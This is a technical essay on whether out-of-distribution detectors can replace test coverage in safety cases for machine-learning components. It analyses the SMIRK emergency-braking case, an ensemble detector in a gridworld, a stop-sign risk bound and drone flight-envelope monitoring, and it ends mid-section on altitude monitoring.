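# Out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for test coverage in safety cases

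## Test coverage, safety cases and out-of-distribution detectors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection techniques monitor a machine-learning model in operation for inputs unlike its training data. An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The system around the model can then respond cautiously, for example by braking or handing control to a person. Safety engineers are interested in these detectors because developers cannot test a model on every input it will meet, and some propose that a detector could substitute for the missing tests.

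### Safety cases and held-out tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a study of cars driven by vision-language-action models, includes "auditable" in its definition, meaning that an outside assessor should be able to trace each claim to its evidence.

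A car might have a forward-facing camera and a model that decides whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. The top claim in its safety case is that the car as a whole brakes for people in its path, and engineers break this down into claims about the parts. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety cases for perception in automated driving, cites an example in which engineers started with the requirement that the car stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing, and derived the requirement that the model place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position.

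*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a camera model of this kind. SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. One of its requirements allows the model to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. As evidence, engineers who had not built the model ran a held-out test, which uses labelled images not used in training, and the model missed 0.18%.

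A result like that estimates how often the model will err on further inputs from the same source. It rests on what Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-world assumption: test inputs come independently from the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose inputs fall into kinds, where kind *k* makes up a share $q_k$ of the test set and the model errs on a fraction $e_k$ of that kind. The test then measures

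$$\text{error rate} = \sum_k q_k\, e_k .$$

If the test set contains no images of some kind $k$, then $q_k = 0$, and the model could fail on every such input without changing the test result.

Adding images improves test coverage less than one might expect. A random sample of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of missing a kind of input that makes up one in 100,000. A large set can also lack variety. SMIRK's verification set holds 208,884 images, but they show only three human figures and two geometric shapes.

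A developer who wants to base the whole safety case on the held-out test therefore also has to make the coverage claim, which is that the tests included every kind of input that could lead to a hazard. Car developers cannot easily ignore inputs that the tests may have missed, because ISO 21448, the automotive standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires them to reduce the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios as well as known ones.

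### Inside the design domain, outside the training data

Safety cases limit the problem by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately tiny. It covers single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of the field, uses a diagram to explain why a car that stays inside its ODD will still meet unfamiliar inputs. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could encounter in the world. The ODD, C, lies inside W. The part of the ODD that the model has learned, M, lies inside C and contains gaps, labelled B.

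Their example is a model that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside C if the manufacturer built the car for Europe. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may fall in C but outside M. A sign falls in B if training failed to teach it because the developers tuned the model for the best overall score.

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) includes children, but its development data contain only two men and a woman. An image of a child is therefore inside the ODD but OOD for the model. Even with the detector switched on, SMIRK missed children within 50 m in only 0.81% of images. An OOD input does not necessarily cause an error, and Hodge and colleagues warn safety engineers against treating one as automatically unsafe.

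Hodge and colleagues count the gaps in B as OOD with respect to the model. But if "in-distribution" means drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, a sign that was in the training images but that the model failed to learn is in-distribution. The definition matters because a detector that measures distance from the training data will tend to score such an input as familiar.

Inputs can also be novel in different ways. In a covariate shift, the appearance of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A camera model trained on daytime images and run at night undergoes a covariate shift, because a pedestrian in the dark is still a pedestrian. In a semantic shift, a new kind of object appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that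 encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles. It treats the two shifts as independent axes, so a bicycle at night is novel on both.

Both kinds of shift matter for the braking car, though the night-time pedestrian is arguably more worrying. According to Yang and colleagues, work on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, while researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a model keeps working. Evidence that a detector spots new classes of object is therefore weak evidence that it will react to fog. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that different novel inputs may call for different responses, such as removing noise, discarding the image or retraining the model.

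### How a detector works

To build a detector, the developer first uses the training data to establish what familiar inputs look like, either through the classifier itself or through a separate model. The developer then picks a scoring function that turns any image into a single number, and sets a threshold for that number. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) sets the threshold on in-distribution data so that the detector accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs, by convention 95% in image benchmarks. In operation, the detector scores each new image and raises an alarm if the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

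A threshold chosen this way sets how often the detector rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it accepts novel ones, because the calculation uses no novel inputs.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed as a baseline. A classifier computes a raw number $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into values that sum to one. The score is the largest of these:

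$$s(x) = \max_y \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}} .$$

The detector raises an alarm when the classifier assigns a low probability to its predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this value is useful for ranking inputs but misleading as a probability. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave its predictions an average probability of 91% on images of random noise, but the detector could still separate most of the noise from real digits because real digits tended to score even higher.

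Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax probability with an energy score computed from the same logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant, often 1, and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. The softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. The energy score retains their overall size. In one pair of images from their paper, a familiar photograph and a novel picture of a house number received softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate. Their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

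The Mahalanobis score looks one step further back, at the activations inside the network. Write $h(x)$ for the vector of activations in a late layer. From the training data the developer computes the mean vector $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how familiar inputs spread around those means. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses this distance to detect novel inputs, and the score is the distance to the nearest class:

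$$d(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c) .$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to displacements in directions where familiar inputs vary little. A displacement of 2 adds 1 to the score along an axis where familiar inputs have variance 4, and 16 along an independent axis where they have variance 0.25.

The fourth kind of detector is an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because it is trained only on familiar images, it should rebuild novel ones badly, so the mean squared difference between the original and the copy serves as the score. SMIRK uses an autoencoder that compresses its input by about 97%, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.004.

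Borg and colleagues report that this took a lot of tuning. When they gave the autoencoder the whole camera frame, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object on the road barely changed the error, so they switched to a crop around the detected object. The autoencoder still could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects within 10 m.

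The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores all come from the network they are supposed to monitor, whereas the autoencoder learns its own representation of the images. Hodge and colleagues observe that building the detector into the model is efficient but ties the detector's performance closely to the model's.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a team tries a detector on 1,000 familiar images and 100 novel ones, and treats every novel image as one that needs an alarm. It sets the threshold to accept 95% of the familiar images and gets these counts:

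| | Accepted | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Novel images | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of inputs needing an alarm that the detector accepts, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that it rejects, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Image benchmarks usually report FPR95, the share of novel inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The example uses this threshold, so its FPR95 equals its miss rate, 40%.

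Papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose the 60 novel images that triggered an alarm each score as more novel than all 1,000 familiar images, and the 40 that were missed each score as more novel than 850 of them. The detector then orders 60 × 1,000 + 40 × 850 = 94,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs correctly. Its AUROC is therefore 0.94, which is usually considered good, even though it misses 40% of the novel images.

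The misses are not visible in the AUROC because it summarises performance over every threshold, including many that would be impractical in a car. The team could catch all 100 novel images by loosening the threshold, but the detector would also reject 150 familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 15%. At ten frames a second, that averages three false alarms every two seconds.

Real detectors show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues compared two detection scores on a classifier trained on small photographs, using images of house numbers as the novel inputs. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.919 and an FPR95 of 48%. The energy score had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.910, but its FPR95 was 36%, so choosing by AUROC alone would select the detector that misses more novel images.

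The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different papers. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their false positives are novel inputs that the detector accepted. In papers that treat novel inputs as positive, a false positive is a false alarm. A safety requirement that specifies only a "false positive rate" is therefore ambiguous.

Accuracy is not a useful measure when one class is much rarer than the other, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 1,000 of the 1,100 toy images, or 91%. The imbalance would be much greater on the road. If one input in 10,000 were novel, the toy detector would produce roughly 50,000 false alarms and 60 justified ones per million inputs.

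False alarms can also create hazards. In SMIRK, an alarm cancels braking, because the designers wanted to keep the car from braking hard for objects that are not people. On the verification set, the autoencoder rejected every geometric shape, as intended, but it also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 m from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still within the 7% requirement. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the set's only adult man, a construction worker who does not appear in the training data. Without the autoencoder, the model had missed him in only 54 of about 69,000 images. The autoencoder correctly flagged him as novel, but its alarms would stop the car from braking for a pedestrian the model had recognised.

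## The case for runtime detection in place of test coverage

Developers who cannot claim that their tests cover the hazardous inputs can instead claim that the running system will detect any the tests missed, in time to respond safely. Engineers would then not have to test a braking system on every object that might stand in the road, as long as its detector raises an alarm for the objects they left out.

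### The argument and its premises

In its strongest form, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The model is acceptably safe on inputs like those in the tests.
2. Every other input on which the model could cause a hazard triggers the detector.
3. The alarm comes early enough for the fallback to work.
4. The fallback is safe, even when the alarm is false.
5. Therefore the system is also acceptably safe on inputs that nobody tested.

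The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion must doubt a premise. If an input resembles the tests, the first premise covers it. If it does not, either the model handles it harmlessly, or the detector raises an alarm and the fallback takes over in time.

Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) set similar conditions in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*. They write that a detector helps prevent hazards only if it identifies the novelty associated with increased risk, and does so accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state.

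How hard each premise is to support depends on what counts as being "like" the tests. A developer could count an input as like the tests whenever the detector accepts it. The second premise is then true by definition, but the first becomes much harder to support, because the developer has to show that the model is safe on everything the detector accepts. Alternatively, the developer could describe the tested inputs in ordinary terms, such as "upright adults in daylight". The first premise is then easier to support, but the detector has to catch every hazardous input outside that description.

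These two boundaries can lie far apart. SMIRK's development data contain no children, yet its autoencoder rejected as unfamiliar only 203 of the 63,408 verification images in which the model had found a child. The evidence that SMIRK recognises children comes from testing the model on images of a child, and the autoencoder would not have made up for skipping that test.

Safety cases usually aim for an acceptably low risk, so the second premise does not have to hold for literally every input. Let $u$ be the share of inputs in operation that are unlike the tests, and $h$ the fraction of those on which the system would cause harm if it had no detector. Let $m$ be the detector's miss rate on these harmful inputs, and $g$ the probability that the fallback comes too late or fails after an alarm. Leaving aside harm from false alarms, the risk from untested inputs is

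$$R = u\,h\,\bigl[\,m + (1-m)\,g\,\bigr].$$

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unlike the tests, and the system on its own would cause harm on a tenth of those, or one input in 10,000 overall. Adding a detector that misses 5% of the unfamiliar inputs and a fallback that fails 2% of the time would reduce the harm rate to about seven in a million. A perfect detector with the same fallback would still leave a rate of two in a million.

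In the formula, $u$ and $h$ depend on the outside world and are very hard to estimate for situations that nobody has recorded. But $u\,h$ can never exceed one, so if engineers could show that $m$ and $g$ are tiny, they would have a bound on the risk without knowing how often the unexpected happens. It is difficult to show this for $m$, however, because it is itself an average over hazardous inputs that nobody has collected.

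### Why the argument appeals

The main attraction is that nobody can list everything that might happen on an open road. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give an example that shows how quickly a list grows. Their paper presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for building the safety case of a machine-learning component, and applies it to a model that detects stop signs. They name six features that could affect the model: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which gives

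$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations, and one of their data requirements calls for images of every viable one. Another feature with four levels would raise the total to 6,912. The list also contains only features that the engineers thought of.

Even SMIRK, which operates on an almost empty road, has this problem. Its engineers divided pedestrian scenarios by starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25 of them, chosen so that every pair of values occurred together at least once.

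The developer builds a detector from existing training data, without needing such a list. The same detector is supposed to react to any hazard that differs from those data.

Recognising novelty also seems easier than responding correctly to it. A driver abroad who cannot read a road sign can usually tell that she cannot read it. To classify the sign correctly, a model would need to have learned what it means, whereas a detector only has to establish that it does not match the signs in the training data. The analogy is limited because the driver knows a good deal about signs in general, while a detector has only a score and a threshold, usually set without any out-of-distribution examples.

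Without such a check, a system acts on whatever the model produces. Eilers and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning, in which a model called an agent learns to choose actions through rewards. The agent outputs an action in every state, including states where its training gave it no basis for choosing a safe action.

### What the standards and AMLAS require

Supporters of runtime detection can cite the automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, often called SOTIF. The current edition dates from 2022, and a revision was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

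ISO's table of contents for the 2022 edition lists a clause on evaluating the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. Borg and colleagues, who followed a draft of the standard when they built SMIRK, describe a process in which developers look for hazardous scenarios they had not anticipated. Any they find become known scenarios, which they can then address and test. They also estimate how likely the system is to meet the hazardous scenarios they did not find, and they have to modify the system if the remaining risk is too high.

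A detector is one possible modification, and a developer could reasonably include it in a SOTIF argument because it might reduce the harm from scenarios that stay unknown. The developer would still have to estimate the remaining risk, which in the formula above requires defending a value for the miss rate. The idea that a detector can replace the search for unknown scenarios is an inference from the standard's aim, but the process Borg and colleagues describe includes that search.

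AMLAS supports monitoring more directly. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to record their assumptions about the inputs the model will encounter and their strategies for identifying when the system is operating outside its safe scope. They write that identifying this requires monitors aligned with the description of the operating environment. They also call for online monitoring of the model's performance against its safety requirements. If the model stops meeting them, the wider system has to recover, for example by switching to another component or operating mode.

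None of this requires an OOD detector, since a light sensor that registers nightfall would also be a monitor aligned with the operating environment. Paterson and colleagues concede that complete test coverage is unlikely for most real-world systems, and they recommend looking for additional forms of verification. They then discuss formal verification, which can prove, for some models, that small changes to an input will not change the output. They bring in monitoring at a later stage, to deal with changes and violated assumptions after deployment, and they list developing suitable monitoring mechanisms as an open question.

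SMIRK's safety case, which follows the 2021 edition of AMLAS, makes the more specific claim that the design sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs. An image from a dirty camera is an erroneous input in the ordinary sense, but a sharp image of an unfamiliar object is not obviously one. Borg and colleagues chose to support the claim with an OOD detector. The corresponding claim in the 2025 version of the AMLAS argument is broader and covers the management of violated deployment assumptions throughout the system's life.

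ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers vehicle systems that use AI. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than a full international standard. ISO describes it as setting out properties of AI systems that developers can use to construct a safety claim, with a focus on machine learning but without the details of particular methods. All About Industries, a trade publication, lists runtime safeguards and operational monitoring among the kinds of evidence a developer needs under ISO/PAS 8800, along with datasets and test results. On this second-hand account, runtime safeguards belong in the safety case alongside tests, which falls short of letting them replace tests.

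### SMIRK as a worked example

SMIRK is an early example of a safety case that depends on an OOD detector. Borg and colleagues believed it was the first complete and fully transparent safety case for a machine-learning component in driver assistance. They call the detector and the logic around it a "safety cage".

When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network that the engineers had trained to find pedestrians. If YOLOv5 detects a pedestrian, the autoencoder checks the part of the image around the detection. If the autoencoder classifies that part as too unfamiliar, SMIRK discards the detection and does not brake. Simple rules, such as that a pedestrian cannot be in midair, provide a further check.

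The engineers identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver could often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could not counteract ghost braking. The detector is meant to address ghost braking by fulfilling the requirement that the system shall reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

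To test this requirement, the engineers used five geometric shapes as novel objects. Cylinders appeared in the development data, spheres and cones in an internal test set, and cubes and pyramids in the independent verification set. They set the autoencoder's threshold so that it rejected about as many images as there were novel ones in their validation data, where the novel objects were cylinders. The other four shapes therefore tested whether a threshold chosen using cylinders would work for other novel objects.

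A separate requirement allows at most 0.1% false positives per image for objects within 80 m. The results were as follows:

| Image set | Model alone | Model with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 444 of 105,588 (0.42%) | 13 of 105,588 (0.012%) |
| Verification | 330 of 158,066 (0.21%) | 23 of 158,066 (0.015%) |

On both sets, the model met the requirement only with the autoencoder, so the detector is essential to SMIRK's safety case. The remaining false positives were all images of pedestrians that the model had located too inaccurately, and braking for them would be the right response.

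However, the percentages depend heavily on the mix of images. Only about 3% of the verification images contain no pedestrian, so a model that produces false positives on 0.21% of all images could be producing them on several percent of the images without pedestrians. On a road with more traffic cones and fewer people, the same model would have a much higher false-positive rate, and the detector would have more false positives to catch.

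These results support the premise that every other hazardous input triggers the detector, but only over a narrow range of inputs. The autoencoder rejected every shape that the model had mistaken for a pedestrian, including kinds of shape that played no part in setting the threshold. However, the model's false positives came from cones, spheres, pyramids and people, and apparently not from cubes, so the detector had only three new kinds of object to catch. The engineers recorded each shape in 20 scenarios that differed only in its distance and the direction it crossed the road. Borg and colleagues mention animals as a possible cause of ghost braking, but the tests included no animals, statues or mannequins.

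SMIRK's developers describe the diversity of their negative examples as very limited, because nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless a script adds it. They also found that the model needed cylinders in its development data to distinguish pedestrians from basic shapes. Some of SMIRK's protection against ghost braking therefore comes from training the model on an example of what to ignore, and a detector was supposed to reduce the need for that kind of preparation.

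A more serious gap is that the autoencoder cannot guard against the other hazard, missed pedestrians, because it only examines objects that YOLOv5 has already identified as pedestrians. If YOLOv5 does not recognise someone crossing the road behind a large umbrella, the autoencoder never receives the image and cannot raise an alarm. For this hazard, SMIRK's safety case makes no claim of out-of-distribution detection and relies on the tests having covered the pedestrians that the car will meet.

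The designers could have run the autoencoder on every object the radar finds on a collision course, and made the car brake for unfamiliar ones. This might have saved the person with the umbrella, but the car would also brake for cones and pyramids. A single response to unfamiliar objects cannot protect against both hazards, because the car must brake to avoid one and not brake to avoid the other.

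SMIRK provides less evidence for the premises about timing and fallback. In the system tests, the recognition component never took more than 51.6 milliseconds to process an image, which is fast enough for a camera that takes ten images a second. The fallback leaves the human driver in control, so its safety depends on the driver paying attention, which the engineers assumed but did not test.

The fallback also has to be safe when the alarm is false, and the evidence for this is mixed. The system tests included 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, which the engineers repeated with small random changes, and SMIRK never braked for a shape. It began braking at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker whom the autoencoder tends to flag as novel. But the autoencoder rejected about 4% of his images in the much larger verification set, so four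 scenarios were probably too few to expose the problem.

The percentage may understate the effect of those rejections. If the autoencoder rejects an object in one image, SMIRK ignores that object from then on, a policy the engineers call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". A single false alarm can therefore prevent the car from braking for the rest of its approach to a pedestrian.

Borg and colleagues gave every shape the same simple radar signature, and they note that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. They also say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They claim to have shown that the component is safe within its simulated design domain, which is much weaker than claiming that a detector can make up for missing tests on an open road.

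### A stronger claim about a smaller world

Eilers and colleagues go further, concluding that their detector "can fulfil the requirements of an assurance argumentation" for systems with ontological uncertainty, by which they mean that developers do not realise their knowledge is incomplete. This is close to the full detection claim, although they present the detector as one of several complementary safety measures.

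The experiment used a gridworld, a simulated grid of 10 by 10 squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal while avoiding obstacles. Each agent in a group trained separately for a million steps. The agents then faced a kind of obstacle that none of them had encountered. They should mostly agree in situations they have learned and disagree in unfamiliar ones.

To measure agreement, Eilers and colleagues count how many agents choose each action and compute the variance of those counts. Suppose eight agents choose among four actions. If all of them choose "up", the counts are 8, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 12. If they split evenly, the counts are 2, 2, 2 and 2, with a variance of 0. A low variance therefore indicates uncertainty.

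Disagreement can also have an innocent explanation. If the goal lies diagonally up and to the right, "up" and "right" are equally good moves. Four agents might choose each, which gives a variance of 4 even though the situation is entirely familiar. Eilers and colleagues correct for this by comparing the scene with a second version, in which a familiar obstacle replaces the unfamiliar one:

$$D = V_{\text{familiar version}} - V_{\text{actual scene}} .$$

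If the agents split two ways in both versions, $D$ is $4 - 4 = 0$ and the detector raises no alarm. If the unfamiliar obstacle makes them split evenly over all four actions, $D$ is $4 - 0 = 4$, which may be enough to trigger one.

Eilers and colleagues evaluated the method for every position of the agent and the unfamiliar obstacle. Without a detector, the mean probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.2%. A detector that used only the agents' disagreement reduced this to 0.39%, and the corrected version reduced it to 0.25%. Both had a false alarm rate of about 11%. They give 0.3% as an example of a safety target, which only the corrected version meets.

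These numbers are good evidence that the detector responds to one kind of new obstacle in one small world. We can learn little from them about the fallback, because Eilers and colleagues assume that an agent will avoid the obstacle by another route whenever the detector raises an alarm. They also chose the safety target as an illustration rather than deriving it from an acceptable level of harm. They acknowledge that they would need more realistic applications to establish whether they have considered all possible scenarios and whether the evidence would be rigorous enough for certification.

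The correction also requires information that a deployed system would not have. The experimenters had to know which obstacle was unfamiliar and what to replace it with to construct the familiar version of the scene. In operation, the detector is supposed to find the unfamiliar object. Eilers and colleagues leave finding a suitable familiar scene to future work.

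## The case for detection as an extra safeguard without a numerical claim

The detection rates for SMIRK and the gridworld cover only novel objects that the experimenters picked. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, doubt that anyone can justify such a rate for the inputs a deployed system will receive. They still recommend learned OOD detectors, which learn from data what counts as familiar, but would leave them out of the calculation that shows the system is safe enough, in effect assuming that the detectors catch nothing.

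### A bound on unflagged failures

Kläs and colleagues use the example of a component that detects stop signs in camera images. It is dangerous for the component to miss a sign without marking its answer as doubtful, because the car may then cross the junction without stopping. Their target is 99.99% statistical confidence that this happens for at most 0.2% of stop-sign images. The target applies to the component alone. The rest of the car may still prevent an accident, for instance by combining several sources of information.

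If the car never leaves its intended scope, public streets in Germany, a held-out test can show that the component misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs. Given 100,000 representative images of German stop signs, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. A failure rate of exactly 0.2% would produce about 200 misses, but the limit has to be lower because a lucky sample can make a component look better than it is.

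A test like this does not have to include every kind of stop sign. If the component always misses a kind that makes up one image in 100,000, that adds only 0.00001 to the failure rate, far less than 0.002. But the images have to be a random sample of what the cars will meet, which is hard to arrange, and a much stricter target would need a much larger sample.

The car will not always stay in scope, though. It may cross into France, Germany may redesign its stop signs, and streets change over the years as new buildings and new kinds of road user appear. Let $o$ be the share of inputs that come from outside the scope. The law of total probability gives

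$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{in scope})\,(1-o) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{out of scope})\,o .$$

The test provides an upper limit, $t$, on the failure rate in scope. It provides nothing for the failure rate out of scope. There are infinitely many inputs outside the scope and no way to sample them representatively, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set that failure rate to one:

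$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le t\,(1-o) + o .$$

The bound is deliberately harsh. It counts every French stop sign as a miss, even though French signs look much like German ones and the component would probably recognise most of them. This spares the developer from guessing how the model behaves on untested inputs. The previous section's formula needed such a guess for $h$, the fraction of unfamiliar inputs that would lead to harm, and the bound in effect sets $h$ to one. The drawback is that $o$ counts in full against the safety target, so even a perfect model only just meets the target once 0.2% of inputs are out of scope.

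Runtime detection can win some of this back. Let $s$ be the share of in-scope failures that the component flags as doubtful, and $d$ the share of out-of-scope inputs that it flags. Subtracting the flagged cases gives

$$P(\text{unsafe}) \le t\,(1-o-s) + o\,(1-d) .$$

The first term covers unflagged failures inside the scope, and the second covers unflagged inputs from outside it. The exact first term is $t(1-o)(1-s)$. The simpler version is too low by $t\,o\,s$, but this is only about three in ten million with the figures below, too small to matter here.

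Kläs and colleagues leave the handling of flagged inputs to the rest of the system, so the bound counts every flagged input as safe and has no term for fallback failure.

### The stop-sign example in numbers

Rearranging the bound shows how good the test result has to be for a given target:

$$t \le \frac{0.002 - o\,(1-d)}{1-o-s} .$$

Kläs and colleagues take $o = 0.0005$, which a manufacturer might derive from the past locations of its vehicles, the images they recorded and the rate at which traffic signs change. They then add two runtime measures in turn. The last column of the table below converts each limit on $t$ into an approximate number of misses at 99.99% confidence.

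| Situation | $o$ | $s$ | $d$ | Highest permitted $t$ | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car never leaves its scope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0020 | 148 |
| Car sometimes leaves, no detection | 0.0005 | 0 | 0 | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| Component also flags some of its own failures | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0021 | about 160 |
| GPS check also flags trips abroad | 0.0005 | 0.30 | 0.495 | 0.0025 | about 190 |

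The value of $s$ comes from an imagined test in which the component flags 85 of about 200 failures. That is 43%, but a sample this small supports a claim of only about 30% at the required confidence. A component that passes the test has fewer than 200 failures in 100,000 images, and a better model has fewer still. With fewer failures on which to measure $s$, the claim becomes weaker unless the developer collects more images.

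Together, the two runtime measures raise the permitted failure rate from 0.0015 to 0.0025, but wrong labels could cancel this gain. If one test image in 1,000 has the wrong label, and each wrong label hides a real failure, the developer has to subtract 0.001 from the permitted rate, which returns it to 0.0015. Kläs and colleagues consider label errors one of the most pressing problems in practice, and they think most projects could not reasonably afford data clean enough for these errors to be ignored.

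### Why a learned detector gets no credit

Kläs and colleagues can quantify the GPS check because it depends on quantities that a manufacturer could estimate. They suppose that trips abroad make up half of the out-of-scope cases and that GPS detects 99% of those, which gives $d = 0.5 \times 0.99 = 0.495$. Both figures are invented, but fleet records could show how often cars leave Germany, and trials could show how often a GPS receiver reports the wrong country. Even a perfect GPS check would only raise $d$ to 0.5, because GPS can't detect out-of-scope cases inside Germany, such as a redesigned sign in Berlin.

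A learned detector might flag the redesigned sign. However, the developer has representative data only from inside the scope, which is enough to measure the detector's false-alarm rate. Collections of novel images can also show that one detector does better than another on those images. Neither result gives the share of all out-of-scope inputs that the detector would catch in operation, for reasons given in a later section. Kläs and colleagues describe such detectors as a "last line of defense" that catches at least some of the problems the developers overlooked.

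In earlier work, they also proposed a form of safety case that could include a detector without a numerical claim. It has two lines of argument, one showing that the system meets a numerical target and the other that the developers have reduced risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a long-established principle in safety engineering. A learned detector would fit the second line, because the developer would only have to argue that it is worth its cost. Kläs and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it follows naturally from their advice to use such detectors and keep them out of the numerical argument.

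In the stop-sign example, giving a learned detector no credit lowers the permitted failure rate only slightly. After the GPS check, about 0.025% of all inputs are out of scope and unflagged. If the developer could assume that a learned detector caught all of them, the permitted failure rate would rise only from 0.0025 to 0.0029.

The picture changes if the car leaves its scope more often. Suppose $o = 0.01$, so that one input in 100 is out of scope. Even a model that never failed in scope would need

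$$0.01\,(1-d) \le 0.002, \quad\text{so}\quad d \ge 0.8 .$$

No test result can compensate for a detection rate below 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the model would need a failure rate of zero, which no finite test can establish, so in practice $d$ must be higher. With $d = 0.9$ and $s = 0.30$, the permitted failure rate is about 0.0014.

With the GPS check from the example ($d = 0.495$), the unflagged out-of-scope inputs alone come to 0.5%, two and a half times the target. A learned detector could close the gap by catching about 60% of the inputs that GPS misses, but the developer would have to show in the safety case that it does. If Kläs and colleagues are right that nobody can show this, the developer has to make out-of-scope inputs rarer. One way is to add France to the scope and collect test images there, which means doing the testing that the detector was supposed to replace.

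The main weakness of this approach is its dependence on $o$. Kläs and colleagues concede that developers usually have to rely partly on expert judgement to estimate $o$, and they ask for estimates pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. At 99.99%, an expert could be wrong at most once in 10,000 such judgements. That may be plausible for the share of trips that cross a border, but it is hard to believe for kinds of road user that do not exist yet. Leaving $d$ unestimated avoids one unsupported number, but a developer concerned about unforeseen situations still has to estimate how often they will occur.

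The estimate also goes out of date. Kläs and colleagues treat $o$ as growing over time. If it grows because signs and streets change, the GPS check will detect a shrinking share of the out-of-scope inputs, so $d$ will fall while $o$ rises. A safety case that holds in the first year may therefore fail later even if the model doesn't change.

### Monitoring measurable limits in flight

Ordinary sensors can check several limits, including GPS position, altitude, speed, camera angle and light. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested such monitors in flight in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Their team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is studying how an air taxi could check its landing site for people. A camera on the aircraft films the ground, and an object-detection network marks any people in the image. The tests used a six-rotor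 drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people.

The team set wider limits for the aircraft than for the model. The drone could fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s. The model's operational design domain (ODD) covered only heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera tilts up to 10 degrees, within marked areas of one airfield. People cover fewer pixels from higher up, fast flight can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes how people look from above. The engineers based the limits on the available training data and their own judgement.

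The monitor checks most of these limits by comparing sensor readings with fixed numbers. For height, the drone's positioning system gives altitude relative to an idealised model of the Earth's shape, so the monitor subtracts the terrain height, taken from a map, to find the distance to the ground.

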